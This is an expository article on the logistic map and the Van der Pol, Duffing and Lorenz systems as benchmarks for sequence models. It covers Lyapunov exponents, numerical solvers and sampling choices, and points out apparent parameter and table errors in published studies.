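# Chaotic and Oscillating Systems as Tests of Sequence Models: The Lorenz, Duffing, Van der Pol and Logistic Benchmarks

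## What are these systems, and what makes a system chaotic?

The logistic map, the Van der Pol oscillator, the Duffing oscillator and the Lorenz system are small sets of equations from population biology, electronics, mechanics and meteorology, respectively. Scientists have studied them for decades, and machine learning researchers now also use them to test sequence models, which take in an ordered series of values and predict the values that follow. Each system takes at most three lines to write down, and a laptop can compute its state at every moment. Depending on their settings, some of these systems repeat the same motion forever, while others are chaotic, so they never repeat and can be predicted only a limited time ahead.

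### States, maps and flows

All four are dynamical systems, meaning each has a state and a rule for changing it. The state is the set of numbers that, together with the rule, determines the system's entire future. For a swinging pendulum, the state is two numbers, the angle and the velocity. A photograph records only the angle, so it doesn't show whether the pendulum is swinging left or right. If a test gives a model only the angle, the velocity is the latent state, the part of the state that the model must infer.

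In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) treated each state of a system as a point in a space with one axis per variable, so the system's history is a curve through that space. If the equations are smooth, exactly one curve passes through each point. A system that returns exactly to an earlier state must therefore repeat what it did after that state the first time, which makes it periodic.

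A map updates the state in discrete steps, for example by computing next year's population from this year's. A flow changes the state continuously, following a differential equation that gives the rate of change of every variable at every instant. Sampling a flow at a fixed interval produces a map, because the state at one sample determines the state at the next. This sampling also turns the flow into a sequence for a model. Churchill and Xiu (2023), in *Flow Map Learning for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, train neural networks to approximate the map from one sample to the next.

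For most purposes, a system's long-run behavior matters more than its start-up phase. *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling* (Gilpin, 2021), which introduced a database of 131 chaotic systems for testing forecasting methods, defines an attractor as the set of states that most starting points approach over time. A pendulum with friction has the simplest possible attractor, a single point at which it hangs still. An attractor that is a single repeating loop is called a limit cycle. Chaotic systems have more complicated attractors, and the easiest way to produce one is with a map of a single variable.

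### The logistic map

The logistic map describes a population that breeds once a season:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the population in season $n$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. While $x$ is small, the population multiplies by about $r$ each season. As $x$ approaches 1, the factor $1 - x$ cuts the next generation down. The ecologist Robert May made the equation famous. *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (May, 1976) called it "arguably the simplest nonlinear difference equation" and described how its behavior changes as $r$ rises.

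Between $r = 1$ and $r = 3$ the population settles at a fixed point, $1 - 1/r$, which is 0.6 at $r = 2.5$. Each season multiplies a small deviation from this point by the slope of the curve there, which is $2 - r$. At $r = 2.5$ the multiplier is $-0.5$, so the deviation halves and changes side every season. At $r = 3$ the multiplier reaches $-1$, and above 3 the deviation grows, so the population no longer settles at the fixed point.

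The population then alternates between a high year and a low year, with values of about 0.80 and 0.51 at $r = 3.2$. As $r$ increases further, the two-year cycle becomes unstable in the same way and is replaced by a cycle of four years, then eight, then sixteen. These period doublings occur at ever closer values of $r$, which converge to about 3.57.

The chaotic region lies above $r = 3.57$. There the series stays between 0 and 1 and, for many values of $r$, never repeats. In some ranges within the region, however, it settles into a repeating cycle. A stable cycle of period three appears at $r = 3.8284$, and May calculated that this cycle and its doublings persist until 3.8495. A benchmark built at $r = 3.83$ would therefore repeat the same three numbers after a start-up phase, while one at 3.9 looks random. Michael Jakobson proved in 1981 that the truly chaotic values of $r$ fill a positive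 share of the axis, whereas May had thought them so rare that their total length was zero. May's practical advice to treat most of the region statistically still holds reasonably well.

At $r = 4$ the series ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1 but spends more time near the two ends than in the middle, with a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$. May compared the behaviour near this setting to a sequence of coin flips, although nothing in the equation is random.

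### How fast an error grows

Suppose two copies of the logistic map run at $r = 4$, one from 0.300000 and the other from 0.300001. Each step multiplies the small gap between them by about the steepness of the curve at the current value, $|4 - 8x|$. Over the first five steps the multipliers are about 1.60, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95 and 3.82, so the gap grows from 0.000001 to about 0.00002. The gap shrinks when the series is near the middle of the interval, where the curve is flat, and almost quadruples when the series is near either end.

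On average, though, it doubles, and a change of variable shows why. Write $x = \sin^2(\pi m/2)$, where $m$ also runs from 0 to 1. The logistic map at $r = 4$ then turns into a much plainer rule:

$$m_{n+1} = \begin{cases} 2m_n & \text{if } m_n < \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2m_n & \text{if } m_n > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

This rule has a slope of 2 or $-2$ everywhere, so a small gap in $m$ doubles at every step. One fixed curve links $x$ to $m$, so the effect of converting between them cannot build up over time, and gaps in $x$ must grow at the same average rate.

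An error of 0.000001 that doubles 19 times becomes $0.000001 \times 2^{19} \approx 0.52$. After about 19 steps, then, the two copies are as far apart as two values picked from the series at random, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely, which cuts the error to 0.000000001, extends the forecast by only ten steps, because $2^{10}$ is about a thousand.

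The Lyapunov exponent puts a number on this. It is the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate, and for a map $f$ with one variable it is the long-run average of the logarithm of the multipliers:

$$\lambda = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \ln |f'(x_n)|$$

A small gap $d$ becomes roughly $d\,e^{\lambda n}$ after $n$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. For the logistic map, the exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ per step at $r = 4$ and $-0.693$ at $r = 2.5$, where deviations halve at each step. The Lyapunov time is one divided by the largest exponent, and a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time. At $r = 4$ it is 1.44 steps, so the 19 steps of the example are about 13 Lyapunov times.

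The exponent describes how fast two trajectories separate while the gap between them is still small. Once the gap is as wide as the attractor, it cannot grow further. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* that the size of the final gap does not measure the strength of the chaos, because a weakly chaotic system with a large attractor can end with a bigger gap than a strongly chaotic system with a small attractor.

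Chaos is deterministic, bounded, non-repeating motion in which small differences grow exponentially. Each part of this definition is needed. Repeatedly doubling a number also makes small differences grow exponentially, but it is not chaotic because the values grow without bound. Coin flips never settle into a repeating pattern, but no rule determines the next flip. In systems that stay bounded, a positive largest Lyapunov exponent indicates chaos.

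Mathematicians have stricter definitions of chaos. The one Jalan and colleagues give for maps of an interval requires sensitivity to the starting point, periodic points arbitrarily close to every state, and trajectories that lead from any region to any other. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the word "chaos" does not occur in Lorenz's 1963 paper, and May credits it to the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, whose 1975 paper was titled "Period Three Implies Chaos".

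### Two oscillators, one of which needs a push

Balthasar van der Pol, a Dutch physicist, arrived at his oscillator in the 1920s while studying electronic circuits that contained a triode, an early amplifying valve. It is a flow with two variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \mu(1 - x^2)\,y - x$$

Without the term in $\mu$, the Van der Pol equation describes an ordinary frictionless spring. The extra term acts as negative friction when $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, speeding the motion up, and as ordinary friction outside that range, slowing it down. Small swings therefore grow and large swings shrink until both reach the same loop, a limit cycle on which $x$ swings between roughly $-2$ and 2. Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks*, set $\mu$ to 2 in a benchmark where one network must learn several systems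 in turn. At that value, one lap takes about 7.6 time units.

The largest Lyapunov exponent of this oscillator is zero. If two copies start on the loop with one a hundredth of a time unit ahead of the other, that lead stays the same lap after lap. The second exponent (a system has as many as it has variables) is negative, since a copy that starts slightly off the loop drifts back onto it. An error in the system's position along the loop therefore neither dies out nor keeps growing, which makes the oscillator a useful comparison for the chaotic systems.

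A larger $\mu$ cannot make the Van der Pol oscillator chaotic, and neither can any other change to its two equations that keeps them smooth and free of outside driving. As May explains, trajectories of a flow cannot cross, and a closed curve in a plane has an inside and an outside. A trajectory that stays in a bounded part of the plane without crossing itself must therefore approach a resting point, a loop or, more rarely, a chain of resting points and the paths that join them. With three variables, a trajectory can pass over or under its earlier path, so this restriction disappears.

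Counting Lyapunov exponents also shows that a chaotic flow needs at least three variables to settle on an attractor. Gilpin notes that a chaotic flow has at least one positive exponent, exactly one zero exponent and, if it settles on an attractor, at least one negative exponent. A flow has one exponent per variable, so two variables are too few. The argument doesn't apply to maps, because their states jump, so the logistic map can be chaotic with only one variable.

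The Duffing oscillator shows what a third variable does. Gilpin traces it to Georg Duffing's 1918 work on forced oscillations. It describes a mass on a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches, with friction and a rhythmic outside push:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\delta y - \alpha x - \beta x^3 + \gamma\cos(\omega t)$$

A common choice is $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives the mass two resting points, at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, with a hump in potential energy between them. Without the push ($\gamma = 0$), friction brings the mass to a stop at one of these points. Without friction as well, the mass oscillates forever, and its position and velocity trace a closed loop whose size depends on how it started. Neither case can be chaotic, by the earlier argument about the plane.

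With the push on, $x$ and $y$ no longer determine the future by themselves. The third state variable is the phase of the push, which is how far it is through its cycle. A test that gives a model $x$ and $y$ but not the phase therefore leaves out part of the state. At the textbook settings $\delta = 0.3$ and $\omega = 1.2$, a weak push of $\gamma = 0.2$ makes the mass swing regularly within one hollow. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the mass hops between the hollows at irregular times, and the motion is chaotic. At $\gamma = 0.65$ the motion is periodic again, so driving makes chaos possible but does not guarantee it.

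The same is true of Van der Pol's equations, which can become chaotic under a periodic force. Gilpin's collection of chaotic systems includes the forced version, while Hashemi and colleagues use the unforced one, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a benchmark's system is chaotic. Below, "Van der Pol oscillator" means the unforced system.

### The Lorenz system

Edward Lorenz was a meteorologist at MIT who wanted to know whether weather is predictable far in advance. He took a model of a fluid layer with a warm floor and a cool ceiling, due to Barry Saltzman, and cut it down to three variables:

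$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

The variable $x$ measures how strongly the fluid circulates, $y$ the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and $z$ how far the temperature profile from floor to ceiling departs from a straight line. The parameter $\rho$ (Lorenz wrote $r$) measures how strongly the floor heats the fluid. As Lorenz himself said, the equations describe real fluid poorly once convection is strong. Later users have mostly been interested in how the equations behave rather than in modelling fluids.

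Lorenz set $\sigma = 10$ and $\beta = 8/3$. With those values the fluid can circulate steadily in either direction, but the steady flow becomes unstable once $\rho$ exceeds about 24.74. He chose $\rho = 28$, a little above that threshold. Churchill and Xiu use the same three values six decades later, as do Hashemi and colleagues.

Lorenz solved the equations numerically in steps of 0.01 time units. For about 1,650 steps, the solution oscillated around one of the two steady states with slowly growing swings. It then crossed to the other and kept switching sides at irregular intervals, making one, two, three or more swings before each switch. Plotted in three dimensions, the trajectory traces two spirals that resemble the wings of a butterfly.

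The wings are also very thin. Lorenz calculated that any small volume of starting states shrinks at the constant rate $\sigma + \beta + 1 \approx 13.67$, or by a factor of about 860,000 in one time unit. States inside that volume still move apart, because the flow stretches it in one direction while squeezing it much faster in another. The Lyapunov exponents measure these rates. The largest is about 0.905 per time unit, the next is zero, and the last is about $-14.57$, since the three must add up to $-13.67$.

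An exponent of 0.905 gives a Lyapunov time of about 1.1 time units. A small error doubles every 0.77 time units, or 77 of the time steps Lorenz used, and an error of one millionth of the attractor's width grows to the full width in about 15 time units.

Lorenz found a second route to nearly the same doubling time, using a method close to what a sequence model does. He plotted each peak of $z$ against the one before, and the points fell on a single curve with a sharp tip in the middle. Someone who didn't know the equations could therefore have forecast the next peak by reading it off the curve. To study how such forecasts go wrong, he replaced the curve with an idealised version, which is the same doubling rule for $m$ that underlies the logistic map at $r = 4$. Under that rule an error doubles from each peak to the next. In his printed table the peaks are on average about 75 steps apart once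 the irregular switching has begun, which agrees well with a doubling time of 77 steps.

### How a sequence model gets from one step to the next

Lorenz's curve predicted the next step, which is also the basic task of a sequence model. The model takes the series so far and estimates the next value. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. On the logistic map, this amounts to learning a parabola from examples.

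Churchill and Xiu distinguish between full and partial observation. If every state variable is observed, the present observation is enough, and a plain network without memory can be used. If some variables are hidden, the model also needs earlier observations. A vector of present and past values, called a delay embedding, can substitute for the hidden variables. The main families of sequence model differ in how they retain information about the past.

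A recurrent network (RNN) carries a hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input, always with the same weights, and computes its prediction from the new state. Hashemi and colleagues use a version in which each number in the new state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one, with some of the old numbers replaced by zero when they are negative. The LSTM and the GRU add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, computed at each step, that set how much old content to keep and how much new content to write. An RNN is itself a dynamical system, with a state and an update rule, so it can have its own fixed points, limit cycles and chaos.

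A state-space model (SSM) also carries a hidden state of fixed size, but its update is linear. The new state is the old state times one matrix, plus the input times another, and any nonlinear operations come between the layers. Because linear updates can be combined, a computer can process many steps of a known sequence in parallel during training. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) uses the same matrices at every step, while Mamba recomputes parts of them from each input, so the input affects how quickly older content fades. Here, "state-space model" means only these linear and input-dependent linear models, though statisticians use the term more broadly and Hashemi and colleagues apply it to their own RNN.

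A transformer makes each prediction from a window of past inputs and has no recurrent state. A mechanism called attention compares the current position with every earlier position in the window, gives each a weight, and takes the weighted sum of their contents. Inputs older than the window have no effect on the prediction. Those inside it stay available in full detail, but a longer window takes more computation.

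A reservoir computer is an RNN in which most of the network never learns. Jalan and colleagues give the standard update:

$$h_{n+1} = (1-a)\,h_n + a\tanh(A h_n + W u_{n+1})$$

The hidden state $h$ is usually much longer than the input $u$. The matrices $A$ and $W$ are random and fixed, and the leakage rate $a$ sets the balance between old and new content in $h$. Training fits only a linear layer that turns $h$ into a prediction, which takes a single regression.

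During this training, the reservoir computer receives the true series at every step, which is called teacher forcing. Afterwards it can run on its own, with each output fed back as the next input. Any of the four families can generate a series in this free-running way. On a chaotic system, each prediction then adds a small error, and the learned dynamics amplify all the earlier errors. A model of the logistic map at $r = 4$ that starts from the exact value but adds an error of 0.000001 at each step will diverge from the true series after about 19 steps. A perfect model that starts with a single error of that size diverges after about as many steps, because the first model's later errors have had less time to grow.

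## Why test sequence models on them?

Most sequence models learn from text, speech or sensor readings, and nobody can write down the process that produced those. Researchers can measure how often a model predicts the next word correctly, but they can compare what it learned with the true rule only when that rule is known, as it is for the Lorenz system and the logistic map. Researchers who use these systems also point out that the equations can generate as much data as needed and that they can make the task easier or harder. They can also compare a model's hidden state with the system's true state.

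### Checking what a network has learned

*Deconstructing Recurrence, Attention, and Gating* (Heidenreich, Vlachas and Koumoutsakos, 2024) traces the practice to 1987, when Alan Lapedes and Robert Farber of Los Alamos National Laboratory trained neural networks to forecast chaotic series. In their report, *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks*, they called chaotic systems "an excellent test bed", partly because the same equations also produce resting points and limit cycles when a parameter changes.

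Their first test was the logistic map at $r = 4$. The network predicted the next value from the current one alone, using five hidden units that each compute an S-shaped function of their input. It trained on 1,000 pairs of neighbouring values, and its typical error on 500 new pairs was 0.00014 of the series' standard deviation. With so few units, Lapedes and Farber could write the network out as a formula, a sum of five S-curves and a straight line, and plot it. Between 0 and 1 the plot was almost identical to the parabola $4x(1-x)$. At $x = 0.5$, their printed formula gives 0.996 and the true map gives 1. At $x = 2$, a value the series never reaches, the formula gives about $-2.8$ and the true map gives $-8$. The network had learned the parabola only where it had data, and testing on values from the same interval could not have shown this.

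Accuracy improved when the network received two earlier values along with the present one. The present value already determines the next, so the earlier values added no information. A model can therefore benefit from history even when the task doesn't require it.

Lapedes and Farber then turned to the Mackey–Glass equation, a flow whose rate of change depends on its own past:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{a\,x(t-\tau)}{1 + x(t-\tau)^{10}} - b\,x(t)$$

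The state here is the whole stretch of values over the last $\tau$ time units, so the present value alone never determines what comes next. At $\tau = 17$, the network in Lapedes and Farber's *How Neural Nets Work* received four values, six steps apart, and predicted the value six steps ahead. To predict further ahead, they either trained a separate network for each distance or fed the six-step network's predictions back in. Feeding predictions back gave better long-range forecasts, which they attributed to short-range prediction being accurate enough to outweigh the compounding of errors.

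Mackey–Glass became a standard benchmark, and Jaeger and Haas (2004), in *Harnessing nonlinearity*, used it to demonstrate a reservoir computer with 1,000 units. After 3,000 steps of the true series, the network forecast the value 84 steps ahead with an error 700 times smaller than that of the best earlier method, and a refined version's error was 2,400 times smaller. They credited the network's large short-term memory. The equation's largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.006 per step, so 84 steps are only half a Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 1.6. The 84-step result therefore mostly reflects how exactly the network had learned the rule and recovered the state. A better measure of forecasting deep into chaos is how long free runs stayed visibly close to the true series, which was about 1,300 steps, or nearly eight Lyapunov times.

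Because Jaeger and Haas knew the true system, they could also check whether the network was equally chaotic. They nudged the network's state by 0.0000001, let the nudged and original copies run freely, and measured how fast the two separated. The rate was 0.0058 per step, compared with 0.0059 for the true equation.

Because the true state is known, researchers can also check what information a network's hidden state contains. In *Time Shifts to Reduce the Size of Reservoir Computers* (2022), the network receives only the $x$ variable of the Lorenz system and must output $z$. Only its linear output layer is trained, so a correct answer means that the hidden state contains $z$ in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This test doesn't show whether a model uses that information to make predictions.

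### Unlimited data, and Gilpin's collection

Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney (2024) note in *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* that anyone can extend a series generated by an equation by running the equation for longer. Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) generate new sequences during training in *CogScale*, a set of 14 synthetic tasks that includes Lorenz forecasting. They argue that this prevents a model from memorising sequences, so it has to learn the rule.

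A good short-range forecast of a chaotic system is weak evidence that a model has found the equation. The attractor is bounded, so a long series passes close to almost every state on it. A model can then forecast by finding a past moment that resembles the present one and repeating what followed. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) reports strong forecasts on chaotic systems from a training-free method that uses a bank of transitions.

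Until 2021 most studies tested their methods on one or two systems, very often Lorenz. Gilpin objected that success on one attractor might not generalise, and that relating a method's errors to a system's mathematical properties requires many systems to compare. He collected 131 chaotic systems named in published work, from fields such as astrophysics, neuroscience and ecology, and reimplemented each one by hand. For each, he had to find parameters and starting values that reproduced the reported chaos, which he calls the main obstacle to adding more systems. He left out discrete maps, including the logistic map, and systems whose chaos eventually dies away.

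Each system comes with 16 ready-made series, one for each combination of coarse or fine sampling, training or test use, one or all variables, and noise or no noise. Gilpin also computed each system's Lyapunov exponents, fractal dimension (a measure of how intricately the attractor fills space) and entropy across time scales.

The systems also run at different speeds. In one of the benchmarks that Hashemi and colleagues adapted from the collection, a laser model completes a cycle in about 0.95 time units and a finance model in 9.9. With the same sampling step, the finance series would have ten times as many points per cycle, and its next value would be much easier to predict. Gilpin therefore found each system's dominant period, using a statistical test against copies of the series with scrambled phases, and sampled every system at the same number of points per period.

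He then compared 16 forecasting methods on all 131 systems. For each system, he tuned how much history each method used, then scored its forecasts on a trajectory from a new starting state. Neural networks did best, led by a transformer and by NBEATS, which forecasts from a window of past values using a stack of fully connected layers. The ranking barely changed when he varied the sampling rate a hundredfold, added noise or switched between eight error measures.

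Users of the code later contributed more systems, and Gilpin (2023) tested 24 methods on 135 of them in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*. The best forecasts stayed accurate for about 14 Lyapunov times on average, whereas entrants in the 1991 Santa Fe competition had aimed for about one.

Many of the 135 systems are similar. Nineteen belong to a single family, and most have quadratic nonlinearities, which helps methods with quadratic terms built in, such as one type of reservoir computer in the 2023 comparison. Gilpin acknowledges that the collection may also be biased because authors tend to publish short, striking equations.

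### How far a tester can adjust the difficulty

A larger Lyapunov exponent ought to make a system harder to forecast. In the 2021 study, the best method's error did rise with the exponent, and fractal dimension and entropy mattered less. In the 2023 study the link was weak, and it disappeared at long horizons. Gilpin suggests that the models may still be too imperfect for the exponent to limit their accuracy, or that other properties of a system matter too. The choice of time unit may also explain some of the difference. The 2023 study reports horizons in Lyapunov times, which already gives strongly chaotic systems a shorter forecast, while the 2021 study used forecasts several periods long.

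Noise is a cruder control. In Gilpin's 2021 tests, the gaps between the methods closed as noise came to dominate the signal, so a very noisy benchmark is little help in choosing the better model.

Hiding variables can make a task impossible. Reversing the signs of both $x$ and $y$ leaves the Lorenz equations unchanged, so a trajectory and its mirror image on the other wing have exactly the same $z$. No model can tell from $z$ alone which wing the system is on. *Reservoir observer enhanced with residual calibration and attention mechanism* (2026) therefore uses $x^2$ and $y^2$ as targets when $z$ is the input.

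### What each system isolates

In the logistic map, each value is a quadratic function of the one before it, so a model needs no memory to predict the next value. If its one-step predictions are poor, it has failed to learn that function.

A model of the Van der Pol oscillator must stay in phase, and errors in speed add up. A free-running model whose cycle is 1% too short will be half a cycle ahead after 50 cycles. Hashemi and colleagues include the oscillator alongside three chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations, the Rössler equations and Chua's circuit. A model that follows the oscillator's cycle but fails on the chaotic systems probably has trouble with error growth, since it can evidently learn a flow.

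A model of the driven Duffing oscillator must infer the phase of the driving force from the motion if it isn't given the phase as input. *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (2026) applied a reservoir computer to 134 of Gilpin's systems, 15 of which depend explicitly on time. For those 15, the method needed one extra slow dimension to represent the driving term. Gilpin's collection treats time as an additional variable in such systems, so a test that hides the drive must keep that variable out of the model's input.

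The Lorenz system tests how a model handles both hidden variables and growing errors, but only if the tester hides some of the three variables, since a model that sees them all needs no memory. In *Next-Generation Reservoir Computing for Dynamical Inference* (2025), a model trained on $x$ alone left the true trajectory after a time comparable to the Lyapunov time, but reproduced the shape of the attractor well over a longer run.

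### Memory tasks and dynamics tasks

The usual tests of memory are copying and recall. In CogScale's copying task, a model reads a string of symbols and reproduces it after a delay. In its recall task, a model reads key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. The symbols are random, so no rule can regenerate a forgotten one, and the model has to store each one unchanged. In a chaotic series, an old observation matters only as evidence about the present state. That state changes at every step, so storing it unchanged would be useless.

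In *A Dynamically Controlled Recurrent Neural Network for Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2019), Fu, Saab and colleagues argued that most standard sequence tasks test memory and that data from differential equations call for different models. They suspected that an LSTM would try to memorise trajectories instead of learning the equation. Their alternative, the DCRNN, adds weighted copies of earlier hidden states to the new one, and a training penalty discourages the hidden state from growing without limit.

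To test this, they drew 200 random starting states for the Lorenz system and used half for training and half for testing. The models saw all three variables and predicted the state 0.01 time units ahead. In each of 100 repetitions the DCRNN had the lowest error, followed by a plain RNN and then the LSTM. The DCRNN's error was on average 80% below the LSTM's. But on memory tasks the DCRNN lost its advantage. It did worse at copying than a strategy that remembers nothing and guesses, and the LSTM beat it at recognising handwritten digits row by row.

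Fu and colleagues' model won 100 times out of 100, which shows that the result was stable within one narrow set-up. The Lorenz system takes about 75 steps of 0.01 to complete a swing, so repeating the present state is a fair forecast, but they compared their model only with the RNN and the LSTM. All three networks had 128 hidden units and the same learning rate, so the LSTM had about four times as many recurrent weights as the plain RNN and was not tuned separately.

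Later comparisons contradict the verdict on the LSTM. Gilpin's 2023 study tuned the length of history for every system and scored long free-running forecasts. The LSTM was among the strongest methods, while the plain RNN was unexpectedly weak and often drifted off the attractor. Later results better support the distinction between the two kinds of task. At CogScale's harder setting, the LSTM's best run had an error of 0.00 on Lorenz forecasting but got 84% of its answers wrong on copying. A transformer had an error of 0.08 on Lorenz and made no mistakes on copying. Mamba did fairly well on both, so one model can have both abilities.

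Whether a task needs memory depends on how much of the state the model is given. Fu and colleagues instead based their distinction on where the data come from, reasoning that a differential equation has no long-term memory because its future depends only on the current state. That is true of the Lorenz equations when a model is given the full state, but a model given only $x$ has to use earlier values. Mackey–Glass is also a differential equation, and its future depends explicitly on past values.

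## How is an equation turned into a sequence task?

Turning the Lorenz equations into a test for a sequence model takes about ten further decisions, and some of these change what the model has to learn. *Adaptive Sensing of Continuous Physical Systems for Machine Learning* (Köster and Uchida, 2026) is a good example because it uses all four of the systems introduced above. Köster and Uchida trained single models to predict the next step of eight systems at once: those four, the Rössler equations, a double pendulum, the Mackey–Glass equation and the Hénon map, a two-variable relative of the logistic map. They took 7,500 samples from each system.

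### Parameters and starting states

The parameters decide whether a series is chaotic at all, so a misprint can change the behaviour readers reproduce. This may have happened with the Duffing oscillator. Köster and Uchida give no equation for it. *Attention-Enhanced Reservoir Computing as a Multiple Dynamical System Approximator* (Köster, Kanno and Uchida, 2025), an earlier study of five systems that uses the same sampling step for Duffing, gives one with a friction of $\delta = 0.5$ and a push of $\gamma = 0.3$ at $\omega = 1.2$. The textbook chaotic values are the reverse, $\delta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. For the mass to keep crossing the hump between its two hollows, the push must supply more energy than friction removes. Melnikov's method, a standard estimate of that threshold, puts it at about $\gamma = 0.42$ for a friction of 0.5, so the printed values will probably produce a regular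 swing inside one hollow. The two studies also differ on the oscillator's Lyapunov exponent. The earlier one reports 21.6 samples per Lyapunov time, which implies an exponent of 0.42, while the later one lists 0.177.

Köster and Uchida list the Van der Pol oscillator as chaotic, with an exponent of 0.025, but give no equation, no value of $\mu$ and no driving force. Without a driving force its largest exponent is zero, so 0.025 must describe a driven version. They took their exponents from the literature, however, so they may have simulated the undriven one. In that case, their 1,500 time units would contain about 200 laps of a single closed curve (at $\mu = 2$), and the model had only that curve to learn. If they simulated the driven version, they don't mention giving the model the phase of the driving force. A conference version of the work, *A General Framework for Neural Adaptive Sensing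 of Dynamical Fields*, names six typical systems and leaves out Van der Pol, although their results cover eight. Their scores on this oscillator therefore can't be used as evidence about limit cycles or chaos.

The starting state usually matters less, but a system needs time to reach its attractor, as in the slow opening of Lorenz's own run. The usual remedy is to discard this start-up phase, but Churchill and Xiu keep it. For the Lorenz system, they draw 10,000 starting states from a small cube around the origin, run each for 10,000 steps of 0.01, and cut five short pieces at random from every run, so most of the pieces come from the attractor.

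A frictionless double pendulum has no attractor. Its energy never changes, so a run that starts with little energy swings gently forever, while one that starts with a lot can tumble chaotically. Discarding the start-up phase doesn't remove this dependence on the starting energy. Köster and Uchida list an exponent of 0.122 for the pendulum, but it is hard to interpret without the starting energy, which they don't give.

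### Solving the equation

Unlike a map, a flow needs a solver. The simplest solver, Euler's method, treats the rate of change as constant over a short step $h$ and moves the state by $h$ times that rate. Small steps give a good approximation, but large ones can create behaviour that the equation doesn't have.

The logistic differential equation shows this well. It describes a population that grows continuously towards a ceiling of 1:

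$$\frac{dP}{dt} = P(1 - P)$$

From any positive start, $P$ moves steadily towards 1 and never oscillates. An Euler step gives

$$P_{n+1} = P_n + h\,P_n(1 - P_n)$$

Rescaling with $x_n = \frac{h}{1+h}P_n$ turns this into

$$x_{n+1} = (1 + h)\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

which is the logistic map with $r = 1 + h$. Everything that happens to the map as $r$ rises now happens to the computed population as the step grows. For $h$ between 1 and 2 it overshoots the ceiling and settles. Just above 2 it alternates forever between a high and a low value. Chaos begins at about 2.57, and $h = 3$ gives the fully chaotic map.

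The differential equation itself does not behave this way. Its exact solution takes $P$ to $Pe^h/(1 + P(e^h - 1))$ after a time $h$, and repeating that rule leads smoothly to 1 however large $h$ is. Sampling an accurate solution at long intervals loses detail but cannot create chaos here, whereas solving the equation numerically in large steps can.

The solver's step and the interval between samples should be chosen separately. *Linking Dynamical Time Scales and Experimental Design to Parameter Identifiability* (2026) solves the Lorenz equations in steps of 0.002 time units, stores the state every 0.01, and in one setting uses a sample only every 0.2. The usual method for generating Mackey–Glass data, which Wringe and colleagues trace to Jaeger, takes Euler steps of 0.1 and keeps every tenth value. Köster and Uchida use a more accurate solver with a self-adjusting step for their ordinary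 differential equations and Euler steps for Mackey–Glass, but don't state the Euler step size.

Two accurate solvers won't produce the same chaotic series, because tiny differences between their results grow. Köster and Uchida's Lorenz run lasts 375 time units. If two groups computed a run that long from the same starting state with different solvers, their series would match only at the beginning, although the statistics would agree. Wringe and colleagues therefore ask authors to state the algorithm and its settings and to publish the data.

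Rounding can destroy chaos. Under the doubling rule for $m$, which is the logistic map at $r = 4$ in another variable, each step removes one binary digit from the stored number. Double-precision arithmetic keeps 53 significant binary digits, so after about 55 steps the computed value is exactly zero and stays there. The logistic form of the same system continues to vary for far longer.

### How often to sample

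The sampling interval determines how much the system changes between one input and the next. Köster and Uchida describe it by the number of samples per Lyapunov time, which should equal one divided by the product of the Lyapunov exponent and the time step. Their reported values for several systems don't match that calculation.

| System | Step | Exponent | Samples per Lyapunov time, printed | Samples per Lyapunov time, recomputed | Whole series, in Lyapunov times |
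|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.05 | 0.905 | 22.0 | 22.1 | 339 |
| Rössler | 0.27 | 0.071 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 142 |
| Van der Pol | 0.20 | 0.025 | 40 | 200 | 38 |
| Duffing | 0.11 | 0.177 | 53.9 | 51.4 | 146 |
| Double pendulum | 0.27 | 0.122 | 60 | 30.4 | 244 |
| Logistic map | 1 | 0.693 | 14.4 | 1.44 | 5,200 |
| Hénon map | 1 | 0.419 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 3,140 |
| Mackey–Glass | 1 | 0.006 | 166.7 | 166.7 | 45 |

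For the logistic map, 1/0.693 is 1.44, so the printed 14.4 looks like a misplaced decimal point. The 40 for Van der Pol is the Lyapunov time in time units, before division by the step. These mistakes don't affect the models' scores, because a one-step error doesn't involve the Lyapunov time, but they mislead anyone who uses the column to judge difficulty. At 14.4 samples per Lyapunov time, a small error would grow by about 7% per step, but on the logistic map at $r = 4$ it doubles. On the Lorenz series it grows by less than 5%.

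Every series has 7,500 samples, but the last column shows that they cover very different numbers of Lyapunov times. The logistic series covers more than a hundred times as many as the Mackey–Glass series, so it includes far more of its system's possible behaviour.

Very fine sampling also makes a trivial forecast look accurate. The attractor's long-run averages imply that the Lorenz variable $x$ typically changes by only about 5% of its standard deviation over 0.01 time units, so repeating the last value gives an error of about 5%. At Köster and Uchida's step of 0.05, the error is about 27%. On the logistic map at $r = 4$, where neighbouring values are uncorrelated, repeating the last value gives an error of 141%, which is worse than always guessing the mean.

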